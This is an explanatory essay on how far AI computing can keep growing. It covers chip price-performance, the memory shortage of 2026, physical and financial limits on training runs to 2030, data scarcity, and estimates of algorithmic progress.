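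All of these figures use the peak speeds on specification sheets, which real programs rarely reach. Prices are also uncertain, because Nvidia doesn't usually publish them for its best chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues had to leave about a third of the GPUs out of their per-dollar calculations.

### What the gains consist of

Nvidia gives a much higher figure, claiming in 2024 that AI computing had improved a thousandfold over eight years, from its P100 chip to its B200, or about 138% a year. This pace is known as Huang's law, after the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang. As Del Sozzo and colleagues point out, the claim compares 16-bit operations on the old chip (19 trillion a second) with 4-bit operations on the new one (20,000 trillion a second). The second number also assumes sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips half the values in a calculation because they are zero.

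The speeds in Epoch AI's hardware data make it possible to split the gain into parts:

| Part of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Faster ordinary circuits, measured at 32 bits | 6.5 |
| Matrix circuits in place of ordinary ones, at 16 bits | 18 |
| 4-bit numbers in place of 16-bit ones | 4 |
| Skipping zeros | 2 |

The second factor assumes that the B200's ordinary circuits would run twice as fast at 16 bits as at 32, as the P100's do. The factors multiply to about 940, and the small remaining difference comes from slightly different speed ratings for the B200. Lower precision and sparsity together account for a factor of eight. At 16 bits throughout, the thousandfold gain falls to about 116-fold.

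Most of these gains are hard to repeat. Going from 16 bits to 4 took two halvings, and two more would leave each number with a single bit. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so developers already need extra steps to keep their models accurate. The switch from ordinary circuits to matrix circuits also happens only once, although designers can keep enlarging and refining the matrix circuits. The first factor, 6.5, is the closest to traditional chip progress, and over eight years it amounts to a doubling about every three years.

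Packaging also explains much of the latest speedup. The B200 is 2.2 times as fast as its predecessor, the H100, in 16-bit arithmetic, but it contains two dies instead of one, so each die is only about 10% faster.

Epoch AI multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, which removes most of the effect of precision from its estimates of performance per dollar. A chip that does twice as many operations at half the precision shows no gain. Some of the effect remains because Nvidia designed its Blackwell Ultra chip to run 4-bit operations about three times as fast as 8-bit ones, instead of the usual twice. By Epoch AI's measure, the version of this chip in the GB300 has about 200 times the performance of the P100 for 5.5 times the price, which makes it 37 times as cost-effective. At 16 bits, it is only about 130 times as fast, or 24 times as cost-effective.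 Even at the lower figure, performance per dollar doubled about every two years.

### Whether Moore's law is dead

People who disagree about whether Moore's law is dead are often talking about different quantities. Intel's Pentium 4 had 42 million transistors in 2000, and Nvidia's B200 had 208 billion in 2024. That is about 5,000 times as many, or a doubling every two years, as Moore predicted in 1975. But the B200 combines two dies, each close to the largest size that chipmaking equipment can print, so some of the growth comes from using more silicon. Nvidia's P100 had 15.3 billion transistors on one die in 2016, and a single B200 die has about 104 billion, so transistors per die doubled about every 2.9 years.

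Moore's 1965 paper was about the cost of transistors as much as their number, and the slowdown is much clearer in cost. The GB300's processor has 13.6 times as many transistors as the P100 and costs 5.5 times as much after inflation. Transistors per dollar have therefore risen only about 2.5-fold in nine years, doubling roughly every seven years. The price includes costly memory and Nvidia's profit, so the cost of making a transistor may have fallen faster. Over the same period, 16-bit computing per dollar rose 24-fold. Cheaper transistors account for a factor of 2.5, and the remaining factor of about ten comes from getting more AI computation out of each transistor.

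The price that buyers of AI chips pay per transistor has nearly stopped falling, but the price of computing for AI has kept falling about as fast as Moore's law would suggest. Whether that continues over the next decade depends mainly on how much more work designers can get out of each transistor, which transistor counts don't measure. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that the rates of improvement they measured will last, because many of the gains came from techniques with diminishing returns, such as lower precision and multiple dies.

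### What specialisation costs

General-purpose processors have fared much worse. At the height of Moore's law, their performance per dollar improved by about 48% a year, which is a 50-fold gain in a decade. Between 2008 and 2013 it improved by about 8% a year, which would only double it in a decade.

This slowdown also undermines the way the industry used to pay for progress. For decades, banks, gamers and physicists bought much the same processors, and their purchases paid for the next generation, which then attracted more buyers. Rapid progress also protected general-purpose chips from specialised rivals, because they soon caught up with any specialised chip that was faster. In a rough break-even calculation, a specialised chip that was twice as fast had to sell about a million units to recover its extra costs when general-purpose chips improved by 48% a year, but only about 81,000 when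 they improved by 8%.

As buyers switch to specialised chips, general processors lose some of the sales that funded their improvement, and they fall further behind. The remaining users have markets too small to justify a specialised chip, or programs that don't split into many identical calculations. Computing used to improve for everyone together, but now it improves faster for users of specialised chips than for everyone else.

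The same division is now appearing within GPUs. Many scientific simulations need 64-bit precision, but AI does not. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 64-bit speed of Nvidia's best chips peaked in 2022 and has fallen since, as the company used the space for low-precision circuits. AMD chose differently, and its best 2025 chip is about 63 times as fast as Nvidia's at 64 bits.

This is compatible with cheaper hardware for AI, which is the main customer for the hardware that is improving fastest. But it counts against Kurzweil's broader claim that information technology as a whole improves exponentially. AI's gains are also more fragile than they look, because they depend on AI continuing to consist mostly of low-precision matrix multiplication. A better method that needed another kind of computation would start out on hardware that improves much more slowly.

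### Memory and the shortage of 2026

A processor can only work on data as fast as memory delivers it, and its arithmetic circuits sit idle when the data arrive late. Engineers call this the memory wall. It affects language models because they have to read their parameters from memory to produce each word. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the number of 16-bit operations a GPU can do for each byte it reads has grown by about 32% a year, or tenfold in roughly eight years. Epoch AI had found a similar gap in 2023, with computing speed doubling every 2.3 years and memory bandwidth every 4.1 years.

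The main remedy so far is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips with a very wide connection to the processor. Nvidia first used it in the P100 in 2016, and bandwidth more than doubled in one generation. But HBM is expensive. Bandwidth per dollar has grown by only 8% a year, and most of the improvement per chip has come from buyers paying more for memory.

Systems have kept improving despite the memory wall, since engineers can also connect many chips so that they share memory. Epoch AI's index of how well hardware runs finished AI models accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. A November 2026 entry in its *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by this index, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Both figures include growth from buying more chips, so they don't show how much cheaper each unit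 of capacity became.

Memory now also limits how many AI chips the industry can make. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the bottlenecks in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging, not processor dies. Del Sozzo and colleagues report that demand from AI data centres has caused a general shortage of memory chips, which is pushing up their prices.

Finished hardware also became more expensive during 2026. TechSpot (2026), which tracks the lowest available prices of graphics cards in ten countries, found that some models had become gradually cheaper in the first half of the year before prices rose in July and August. The newsletter The Signal (2026) cited a report by The Information that the prices of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell and Vera Rubin systems were going up by about 17% in August, which would add at least $5 billion to the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre. Scarce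 memory is a likely cause, but strong demand for the systems could also have raised prices, and the two effects are hard to separate.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, still lists 49% a year, but its price data stop at the end of 2025, so that figure doesn't reflect these increases. A 17% price rise with no change in performance cuts performance per dollar by about 15%, which undoes a little under five months of gains at the earlier rate of progress. A single rise of this size would delay the trend without ending it. A shortage that lasted for years would be more serious, because memory was already the part of the system improving most slowly per dollar.

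### Heat, atoms and factories

Heat is the most immediate physical limit. Nvidia's fastest chip was rated at 171 watts in 2007 and 1,100 watts in 2025, so part of the gain in speed came from using more electricity, but most came from better efficiency. Rahman estimates in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* that the number of operations a leading chip performs per joule doubles about every two years.

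Thermodynamics sets a floor under the energy that conventional computing needs. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at temperature $T$ releases at least

$$E = k_B T \ln 2$$

where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules. At best, according to Rahman, the H100 performs $1.4 \times 10^{12}$ 16-bit operations per joule, so each one takes about $7 \times 10^{-13}$ joules, or 250 million times the Landauer bound for one bit. If efficiency kept doubling every two years, it would take nearly 60 years to close that gap.

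This comparison is too generous, though, because a single multiplication erases many bits. If it erases about a thousand, the gap is 250,000-fold, or about 36 years of progress. Reliability reduces the gap further. The chance that random thermal motion flips a bit is roughly $e^{-E/k_BT}$, where $E$ is the energy used per bit, so a chip that switches $10^{18}$ times a second needs about 75 times the Landauer energy per bit to avoid more than one such error a day. That leaves room for a gain of about 3,000-fold, or some 24 years. These numbers are rough, and wires and leakage will probably stop progress earlier, but the Landauer bound is not a reason to expect a halt in the next few years.

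The size of atoms is a closer limit. Process names such as "2 nanometres" no longer refer to any real dimension, but the thinnest parts of a modern transistor measure around 5 nanometres, or roughly 20 silicon atoms. Six or seven more halvings of area would bring them down to two atoms, which would take about 13 years at one halving every two years. Electrons would start tunnelling through the barriers well before then. Designers can still add transistors by stacking them in layers, but the heat from all the layers then has to escape through the same surface.

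Chipmakers could run out of money for further improvements before they reach physical limits. Each doubling takes far more research effort than it once did, and the cost of a leading-edge factory rose by about 11% a year for 25 years, to roughly $7 billion in 2017. Chip sales grew by only about 5% a year over a similar period. The industry made up the difference by consolidating. In the early 2000s, 25 companies made the most advanced chips, but by the late 2010s only three were still trying to. If those trends continue, the market will be able to support only one such company by some time between 2026 and 2032.

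AI has overturned the assumption about sales. In Epoch AI's data, inflation-adjusted spending on AI chips rose from about $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025. That revenue can pay for more expensive factories and gives chipmakers a reason to expand the supply of memory. But cheaper hardware then depends on spending that keeps rising, whereas the original argument treated cheaper hardware and rising spending as separate reasons to expect more computing.

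## Growth that comes from spending more

The computing used to train the largest AI models has grown far faster than chips have improved, mainly because developers have bought more of it. Epoch AI estimates that training compute has risen 4.4-fold a year since 2010, doubling every 5.6 months. Over ten years, that is growth of about 2.7 million-fold, compared with 32-fold for Moore's law. For leading language models, Epoch AI estimates growth of about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold. The largest training run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took roughly $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP.

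The exact rate depends somewhat on which models one counts. Epoch AI leaves out two versions of the Go-playing program AlphaGo because simulated games took up most of their compute. Including them makes growth look faster before their release and slower afterwards. The frontier trend also slowed once training runs passed about $10^{22}$ FLOP, perhaps because developers then needed large dedicated clusters, though Epoch AI isn't confident of that explanation.

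### What developers pay for

Developers can increase training compute by using more chips, running them for longer or buying faster ones. Epoch AI measured all three for large models since 2018:

| Source of growth | Factor per year | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69 | 40% |
| Longer runs | 1.53 | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41 | 27% |

Each share is the logarithm of its factor divided by the sum of all three logarithms. The factors multiply to about 3.6, less than the 4.2-fold yearly growth Epoch AI measured directly, because many models lack data on one or more factors. For models with complete data, the product grows 4.3-fold a year.

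Only the last row is an improvement in technology. The growth rates in the first two rows multiply to about 2.6, so the number of chip-hours used to train a large model has grown about 2.6-fold a year, and each of those hours costs money.

Price trends imply a similar figure. If compute grows fourfold a year and a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing each year, spending has to grow by a factor of 4/1.5, or about 2.7, each year, which is 19-fold in three years. A run that costs $100 million today would be followed by one costing $1.9 billion in three years and $36 billion in six. If a dollar buys only 1.35 times as much each year, spending has to rise 26-fold in three years instead.

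Runs also can't keep getting longer. Suppose a developer wants a finished model by a certain date and has to fix its chips and methods on the first day of training. An earlier start gives more training time but older technology. If chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate $g$, a run of $T$ years delivers effective compute in proportion to

$$T e^{-gT}$$

which is greatest at $T = 1/g$. Epoch AI estimates that price-performance improves 1.35-fold a year and algorithms threefold. Then $g = \ln(1.35 \times 3) = 1.40$, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. At the current trend, Epoch AI expects frontier runs to reach this length around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

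The length of training runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. If runs stopped getting longer, growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year, unless developers expanded their clusters faster. They would then buy the same total number of chip-hours but need more chips at once.

### Whether the trend can last until 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI studied whether training compute could physically keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. The trend would by then lead to a training run of about $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP. That is 10,000 times as much as GPT-4 probably needed, roughly the same increase as from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

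For power, the study starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which trained on 16,000 H100 chips. At 1,700 watts each, including cooling and other equipment, they needed 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would be 5,000 times larger. Against that, Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double efficiency again and runs to last three times as long:

$$27\ \text{MW} \times \frac{5{,}000}{4 \times 2 \times 3} \approx 5.6\ \text{GW}$$

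The United States has enough generating capacity, about 1,200 gigawatts, but it is difficult to deliver the power for a large training run to one customer. Epoch AI estimated that a single campus could have 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030. For a run spread over several sites, it projected 90 gigawatts for all American data centres, subtracted 60 for uses other than AI, and assumed that the best-supplied company could devote 26% of the remaining 30 to one run. This gives about 8 gigawatts, within a range of 2 to 45.

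The study treats chips, data and latency in the same way. It measures data in tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. The estimate starts from about 500 trillion words of text on the indexed web and adds images, audio and video.

Latency limits how fast a model can be trained because training proceeds in steps. In each step, a batch of data passes through the model's layers one after another, forwards and then backwards, so a step takes a minimum time however many chips share the work. Larger batches reduce the number of steps needed, but beyond a certain size, increasing the batch adds little to what the model learns per step.

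| Constraint | Supply by 2030 | Largest run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power, one campus | 1–5 gigawatts | $10^{28}$ to $3 \times 10^{29}$ |
| Power, several sites | 2–45 gigawatts | $2 \times 10^{28}$ to $2 \times 10^{30}$ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | $10^{29}$ to $5 \times 10^{30}$ |
| Data | 400 trillion–20 quadrillion tokens | $6 \times 10^{28}$ to $2 \times 10^{32}$ |
| Latency | | $3 \times 10^{30}$ to $10^{32}$ |

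Epoch AI concluded that a training run of $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP was likely to be feasible, and that power would probably become the limit first, followed by chips. This is a judgement based on the middle of wide ranges of estimates. At the low end of those ranges, power, chips and data would each prevent such a run. The study deliberately did not consider whether anyone would want to pay for it.

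Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, projects that the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times the compute of those of 2025, on clusters that cost about $200 billion. Epoch AI thinks revenue could justify the spending, since the leading labs' revenues had been tripling each year. It found no single compelling reason for the trends to end before 2030, but named investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most likely causes of a change.

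### Growth in 2026

Chip sales are the broadest measure of whether this is happening. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the computing capacity of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it had grown about sixfold. Growth shows some signs of slowing further, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next chips appear in the sales figures.

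Growth of 2.5-fold a year is far above Moore's law but well below the four- to fivefold growth of training runs. The largest runs can outgrow the total supply only by taking a larger share of it. In 2025 they had plenty of room to do so, because a frontier run occupied only about 2.5% of the world's installed AI capacity. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, capacity grows 2.5-fold and runs don't get longer, a single run would need every AI chip in the world after about six years. In practice the limit would come sooner. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a page of dated findings, estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of global AI compute in 2025, and they need much of it to serve customers.

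The largest sites have grown faster than the total. The largest had the equivalent of 80,000 H100 chips in August 2024 and 760,000 in May 2026. Epoch AI estimates that this record has grown 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. The rate could plausibly be as low as 2.3-fold or as high as 5.1-fold, because the estimate is based on only ten records and the figure for each site is uncertain.

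Epoch AI expected xAI's Colossus 2 to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, and no site to be much larger until the second half of 2027. Meta's Hyperion should then reach 3.7 million at the start of 2028. The recent trend line would reach about 5 million by then, so the largest site will be somewhat below it even if every project finishes on time.

Power has so far been less of an obstacle than the 2024 study suggested. Epoch AI's projection implied that AI data centres in the United States would have about 6.5 gigawatts of power capacity by the end of 2025. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) puts the capacity of AI data centres at 29.6 gigawatts, which seems to be a worldwide figure. Even if only half of that is in the United States, the country is well ahead of the projection.

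Demand has grown faster than any of these measures of supply. In Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Emberson and Sevilla estimate how much text the world's Nvidia Blackwell chips could produce with a large open model. This capacity ranges from 500 million tokens a second for very long inputs to 20 billion for short ones, and it grows 3.4-fold a year. They estimate demand at 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second, growing about tenfold a year. If demand were a tenth of supply today, it would catch up in about two years.

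The paper describes these estimates as highly uncertain, partly because nobody outside the companies knows how large the models behind current demand are. A shortage would have opposite effects on training. It would give companies a reason to build more data centres, but it would also make training more expensive, because the chips could be serving waiting customers instead.

### How long budgets can keep rising

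In *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov expects rising costs to end the present pace of growth in AI training systems. He compares the roughly 24,000 chips that trained GPT-4 in 2022 with the 400,000 to 500,000 much faster ones planned for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, in 2026. Total computing speed rises about 160-fold over those four years, or 3.55-fold a year. The cost of a training system rises 2.35-fold a year, from $4–5 billion in 2024 to $22–28 billion in 2026. At that rate, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which he considers barely plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thinks nobody will pay unless AI has become a transformative commercial success.

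If budgets stop growing, improvement in price-performance is all that remains, at about 1.4-fold a year. Training systems would have become 2,000 times as fast between 2022 and 2028. To repeat that gain would take

$$\frac{\ln 2000}{\ln 1.4} \approx 22.6 \text{ years}$$

or until about 2050.

Several commenters on the post accepted the argument but disputed the numbers. One expected chip production to keep growing 1.3-fold a year and hardware to improve 1.2-fold, for combined growth of 1.56-fold a year, which would shorten the wait to about 17 years. Another pointed out that Nvidia's large profit margins would shrink if demand weakened. Nesov replied that this could cut the cost of a system by 60% at most, which would shorten the wait by about 2.8 years and can happen only once. With either change, growth would still be much slower than it is now.

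Budgets hadn't levelled off by late 2026. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, both faster than the 2.35-fold in Nesov's calculation. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These sums include the cost of serving customers, so they aren't the price of a training system. Still, they make $140 billion in 2028 look less extreme than it did when Nesov wrote.

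The companies that build most of the data centres have less room to increase their spending. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies' capital spending has quadrupled since GPT-4's release, growing about 1.6-fold a year. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, they would have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares. They can do this for years if lenders and shareholders expect a good return, but those expectations can change in much less time than it takes to build a power station.

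Whether the returns are coming is in dispute. Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. Constantin (2026) describes the November 2026 panel's findings in *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*. The panel, led by the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, found that investment in chips and data centres had surpassed earlier booms. It saw no effect yet in macroeconomic data or companies' returns, and wrote that AI "is not yet paying its way".

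This is consistent with the rapid growth of the labs' revenue. A lab can triple its sales while its customers gain little from what they buy, though those customers will eventually stop buying more. If revenue keeps tripling, it can support spending that grows 2.7-fold, but the size of the economy would soon limit both. Five more years of 2.7-fold annual growth would raise the cost of a cluster from $200 billion to about $29 trillion, roughly the annual output of the United States. Spending on training therefore can't keep growing at its recent rate beyond the early 2030s unless AI itself makes the economy much larger.

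### Construction and consent

Large clusters also take longer to build than small ones. Epoch AI estimates the time between planning a project and using the result at different levels of investment:

| What the developer needs | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | About zero |
| Its own chips | $30 million–$1 billion | Half a year |
| A data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
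| A very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| An expanded chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in investment adds about a year to lead times. This slows growth because investors prefer to commit such large sums in stages, waiting to see what one stage earns before paying for the next. Epoch AI's example is OpenAI, which had about $15 billion worth of compute in mid-2025. At its growth rate of 2.2-fold a year, it would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030. The longer lead times would delay this to about 2035.

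The size of the delay is a rough guess, and Epoch AI allows that it could be much smaller. xAI built its first Colossus cluster in 122 days, when one or two years would have been normal, and companies can apply for permits before they have the money. The argument is also about a lab's total computing, so training runs alone could keep growing fivefold for another year or two if labs gave them a larger share. Spending has since sped up, which suggests that investors are less cautious about waiting than Epoch AI assumed. But no site is expected to clearly surpass Colossus 2 for more than a year, which is consistent with lead times starting to matter.

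Local opposition could lengthen them further. In November 2026, according to Constantin, American voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. This suggests that the opposition is not confined to a few places, although people probably tend to organise votes where a project is already unpopular. A company that loses a vote can build elsewhere, but it may lose a year or more of planning and end up farther from a good power supply.

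Developers can depend less on any one site by splitting a training run among several, each with its own grid connection. Technically, this mainly requires enough bandwidth between the sites. In its 2024 study, Epoch AI estimated that links of 4 to 20 petabits a second, which were on trend for existing data centres, would support runs of $3 \times 10^{29}$ to $2 \times 10^{31}$ FLOP. Google probably trained Gemini Ultra across more than one data centre. As of June 2026, though, clusters spanning several campuses were still uncommon, and developers had demonstrated them only below the largest scale. Splitting a run makes power and permission easier to obtain, but it doesn't reduce the number of chips needed or the total cost.

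### Running short of text

The amount of text a model needs grows more slowly than its compute, but it does grow. Training takes about six operations for every parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and every token. If a model has $N$ parameters and trains on $D$ tokens, its training compute is $C \approx 6ND$. Suppose the most efficient ratio of tokens to parameters is $r$. Then $D = rN$, and

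$$D \approx \sqrt{\frac{rC}{6}}$$

Four times as much compute therefore requires twice as much text. Researchers long used a ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. Nesov argues that 240 may be closer for today's sparse models, which use only a small part of their parameters for each token. For these models, $N$ counts only the active parameters. A run of $4 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP then needs 400 trillion tokens, and one of $5 \times 10^{28}$ needs 1,400 trillion. The largest training sets that developers had disclosed when he wrote were 36 and 40 trillion tokens. Experiments suggest that a model can train on the same text about five times with little loss, and up to 15 times with some benefit. Repetition would make 40 trillion tokens equivalent to nearly 200 trillion, and to 600 trillion at best.

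The data limits in the 2024 feasibility study roughly fit a ratio of 20. At 240, the same supply of tokens supports runs only a twelfth as large, in the range of about $5 \times 10^{27}$ to $2 \times 10^{31}$ FLOP, and data could become a limit before power. But developers choose sparse models because they save compute, and if text became scarce they could use denser ones and accept some loss of efficiency.

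Developers can also use the text they have more carefully. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, whose developers pruned, deduplicated and curated the training data. The model has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than Grok 4 but comes close to it on several benchmarks. The report also finds that synthetic data, which is text generated by AI models, still isn't replacing real data in pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training.

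Synthetic data has been more useful in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The developer needs problems and a way to check answers, but can use compute in place of human-written solutions. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* gives this method as a main reason why a shortage of human text needn't stop scaling, and notes that reasoning models improve as developers put more compute into this training.

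Nesov doubted in 2025 that reinforcement learning was creating new abilities. He cited an experiment that gave models many attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better when given few attempts, but the original models overtook them somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts, depending on the benchmark. This suggests that the training mostly made models more reliable at things they could already do occasionally. That is valuable, since a user often can't tell which of 400 answers is right, but it would limit how far the method can go. However, the experiment covered fairly short training, and Nesov acknowledged that much more compute might change the result, as it had for game-playing systems. He expected the question to be largely settled by 2028.

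The AI100 panel concludes that scaling "is running into data and compute constraints", the first of its main conclusions listed in Smith (2026), *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*. On compute, the figures for 2026 support the weaker claim that growth has slowed since 2023 but is still rapid. The panel doesn't expect AI progress to stop, and thinks the field is moving towards better algorithms, smaller models and systems that spend longer reasoning about each question. Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* likewise states that AI capability "is not plateauing", which is compatible with the panel's view of scaling because capability can rise without larger training runs.

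Longer reasoning needs no new text and no larger training run, so it avoids several of the limits above. But it uses chips every time someone asks a question, whereas a model is trained only once. If a model writes ten times as many tokens before it answers, the same data centre can serve roughly a tenth as many requests. Demand for tokens is already growing about three times as fast as supply, so longer reasoning would compete with training for chips and could stop training runs from growing well before computing as a whole stops growing.

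## Whether software improves exponentially too

If budgets level off, most further growth will have to come from better software. Critics have long doubted that it can. In *A Plea for Lean Software* (1995), Niklaus Wirth, who designed the programming language Pascal, cited a rule that software gets slower more quickly than hardware gets faster. He wrote that a text editor from about 1970 could run in 8,000 bytes of memory, while editors of the 1990s needed a hundred times as much. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist known for early work on virtual reality, made a similar argument against Kurzweil and other futurists in his essay *One Half a Manifesto* (2000). He described a "reverse Moore's Law" in which programs grow to use up whatever faster processors and cheaper memory provide.

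Both described much commercial software accurately, but the programs people use are a poor guide to the best known methods. Companies add features, and they let programs grow because memory costs less than programmers' time. To find out whether methods improve, one has to choose a problem and track how much computing the best known method needs to solve it.

In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Katja Grace examined algorithmic progress in logical satisfiability problems, chess and Go, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, optimisation and machine learning. The data were noisy, but better algorithms had contributed roughly 50% to 100% as much as better hardware, mostly through small, steady improvements. However, many people work in these fields and keep records, so the fields may have improved more than most.

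Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson studied a wider range of algorithms in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021), which covers 113 families, each made up of the known ways to solve one problem. About half the families had improved little or not at all. Between 30% and 43%, depending on the size of the problem, had improved at least as fast as hardware, and 14% had improved enormously.

The biggest advances change how the amount of work grows with the size of the problem, so the speedup depends on that size. If an old method needs $n^2$ steps for $n$ items and a new one needs $n \log_2 n$, the new method is about 100 times faster for a thousand items and 50,000 times faster for a million. Such gains tend to come in jumps, and some problems limit how much methods can improve. Mathematicians have proved that sorting by comparing pairs of items takes at least about $n \log_2 n$ comparisons, which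 merge sort had already achieved in 1945. Ordinary software therefore has no common doubling time, and a critic could find as many problems with no progress for decades as Kurzweil could find examples of rapid improvement.

### How researchers measure progress in AI

Computer scientists can work out how many steps a sorting method needs by analysing the method. That isn't practical for complicated neural networks, as *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) explains, so AI researchers rely on measurements. They define algorithmic progress as the fall in training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If an old method needs $C_{\text{old}}$ operations to reach that level and a new one needs $C_{\text{new}}$, the gain is $C_{\text{old}}/C_{\text{new}}$.

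Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI published an early estimate in 2020. They tracked the least compute needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012. By 2019 it took 44 times less compute, which means efficiency doubled about every 16 months. Moore's law would have given only an 11-fold gain over the same seven years.

The standard estimate for language models comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They fitted a formula that relates a model's prediction error to its size, training data and date. They found that the compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a gain of 2.8-fold a year. They also found that growth in compute contributed more to better performance than algorithms did.

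A newer method doesn't need a formula for prediction error. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results on 38 benchmarks into one capability score $C_m$ for each model, and related it to the model's training compute $F_m$:

$$C_m = k \log F_m + b$$

Here $k$ is the amount of capability that more compute buys, and $b$ stands for the quality of the software. To estimate $k$, the researchers compared models of different sizes from the same family, which share algorithms and data. They could then calculate $b$ for every other model and see how fast it rose at the frontier. If $b$ rises by $\Delta b$ in a year, the compute needed for a given score falls by a factor of

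$$e^{\Delta b/k}$$

With their averages, $k = 0.168$ and $\Delta b = 0.297$, the factor is about six.

Because $k$ is in the denominator of an exponent, small errors in it change the estimated gain a lot. If $\Delta b$ is 0.3, a $k$ of 0.20 gives a gain of 4.5-fold a year, and a $k$ of 0.12 gives 12-fold. The researchers had only three model families from which to estimate $k$, all versions of Meta's Llama with four models each. The oldest two families imply gains of five- and fourfold a year, but Llama 3.1 implies 20-fold, for reasons the researchers could not identify. With statistical error included, the estimates range from 1 (no progress) to 50.

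### Why estimates run from 3 to 60

Estimates from late 2025 differ by a factor of 20, mainly because researchers are asking different questions. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates progress of about 3.5-fold a year from models' performance on software tasks. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025), a post for MIRI, estimates 16- to 60-fold a year.

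| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year | Range given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3 | 1.5–64 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Mostly pre-training | 3.5 | 2–40 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, main method | Frontier models, without distilled ones | 6 | 1–50 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, direct comparison | Models with similar scores | 10 | 2–400 |
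| Scher | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16 (median) or 57 (mean) | 2–200 |

Scher measures catch-up progress by picking a capability level, finding the first model to reach it, and tracking how quickly later models reach it with less compute. Frontier progress is how much software advances improve the most capable models when compute is held constant. The catch-up rate is useful for estimating how soon small companies can copy today's best model, but predicting next year's best model requires the frontier rate.

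Catching up is easier partly because of distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Training DistilBERT, an early example, took 3% of the compute used to train the language model BERT, and it kept 97% of BERT's abilities. Compute estimates usually count only that 3%, even though DistilBERT could not have existed without BERT. Scher reasonably includes distilled models, because companies that want to catch up can use them. But a developer at the frontier has no better model to distil from, so much of the catch-up gain is unavailable to it.

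Scher's headline figure also depends heavily on how he averages. He fits a separate trend at each of several capability levels. Most show gains of about 9- to 70-fold a year, but one, which covers only seven months of 2025, shows 30,000-fold. Without that level, his weighted mean falls from 57 to about 25. The median, 16, is the better summary because such outliers barely affect it. Scher himself does not take the 60-fold figure at face value and expects about 20-fold for the following year.

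The same method can produce absurd results over short periods. OpenAI's GPT-5 appeared about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly on roughly a fifth of the compute. At that rate, efficiency would improve by a factor of $5^{12}$, or about 244 million, in a year. More likely, the two companies' methods already differed when Grok 4 came out. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows that such differences can also distort statistical estimates. If the labs with the best methods also train the largest models, a regression attributes some of the gains from better methods to compute and underestimates software progress. It overestimates software progress if labs with good methods use less compute.

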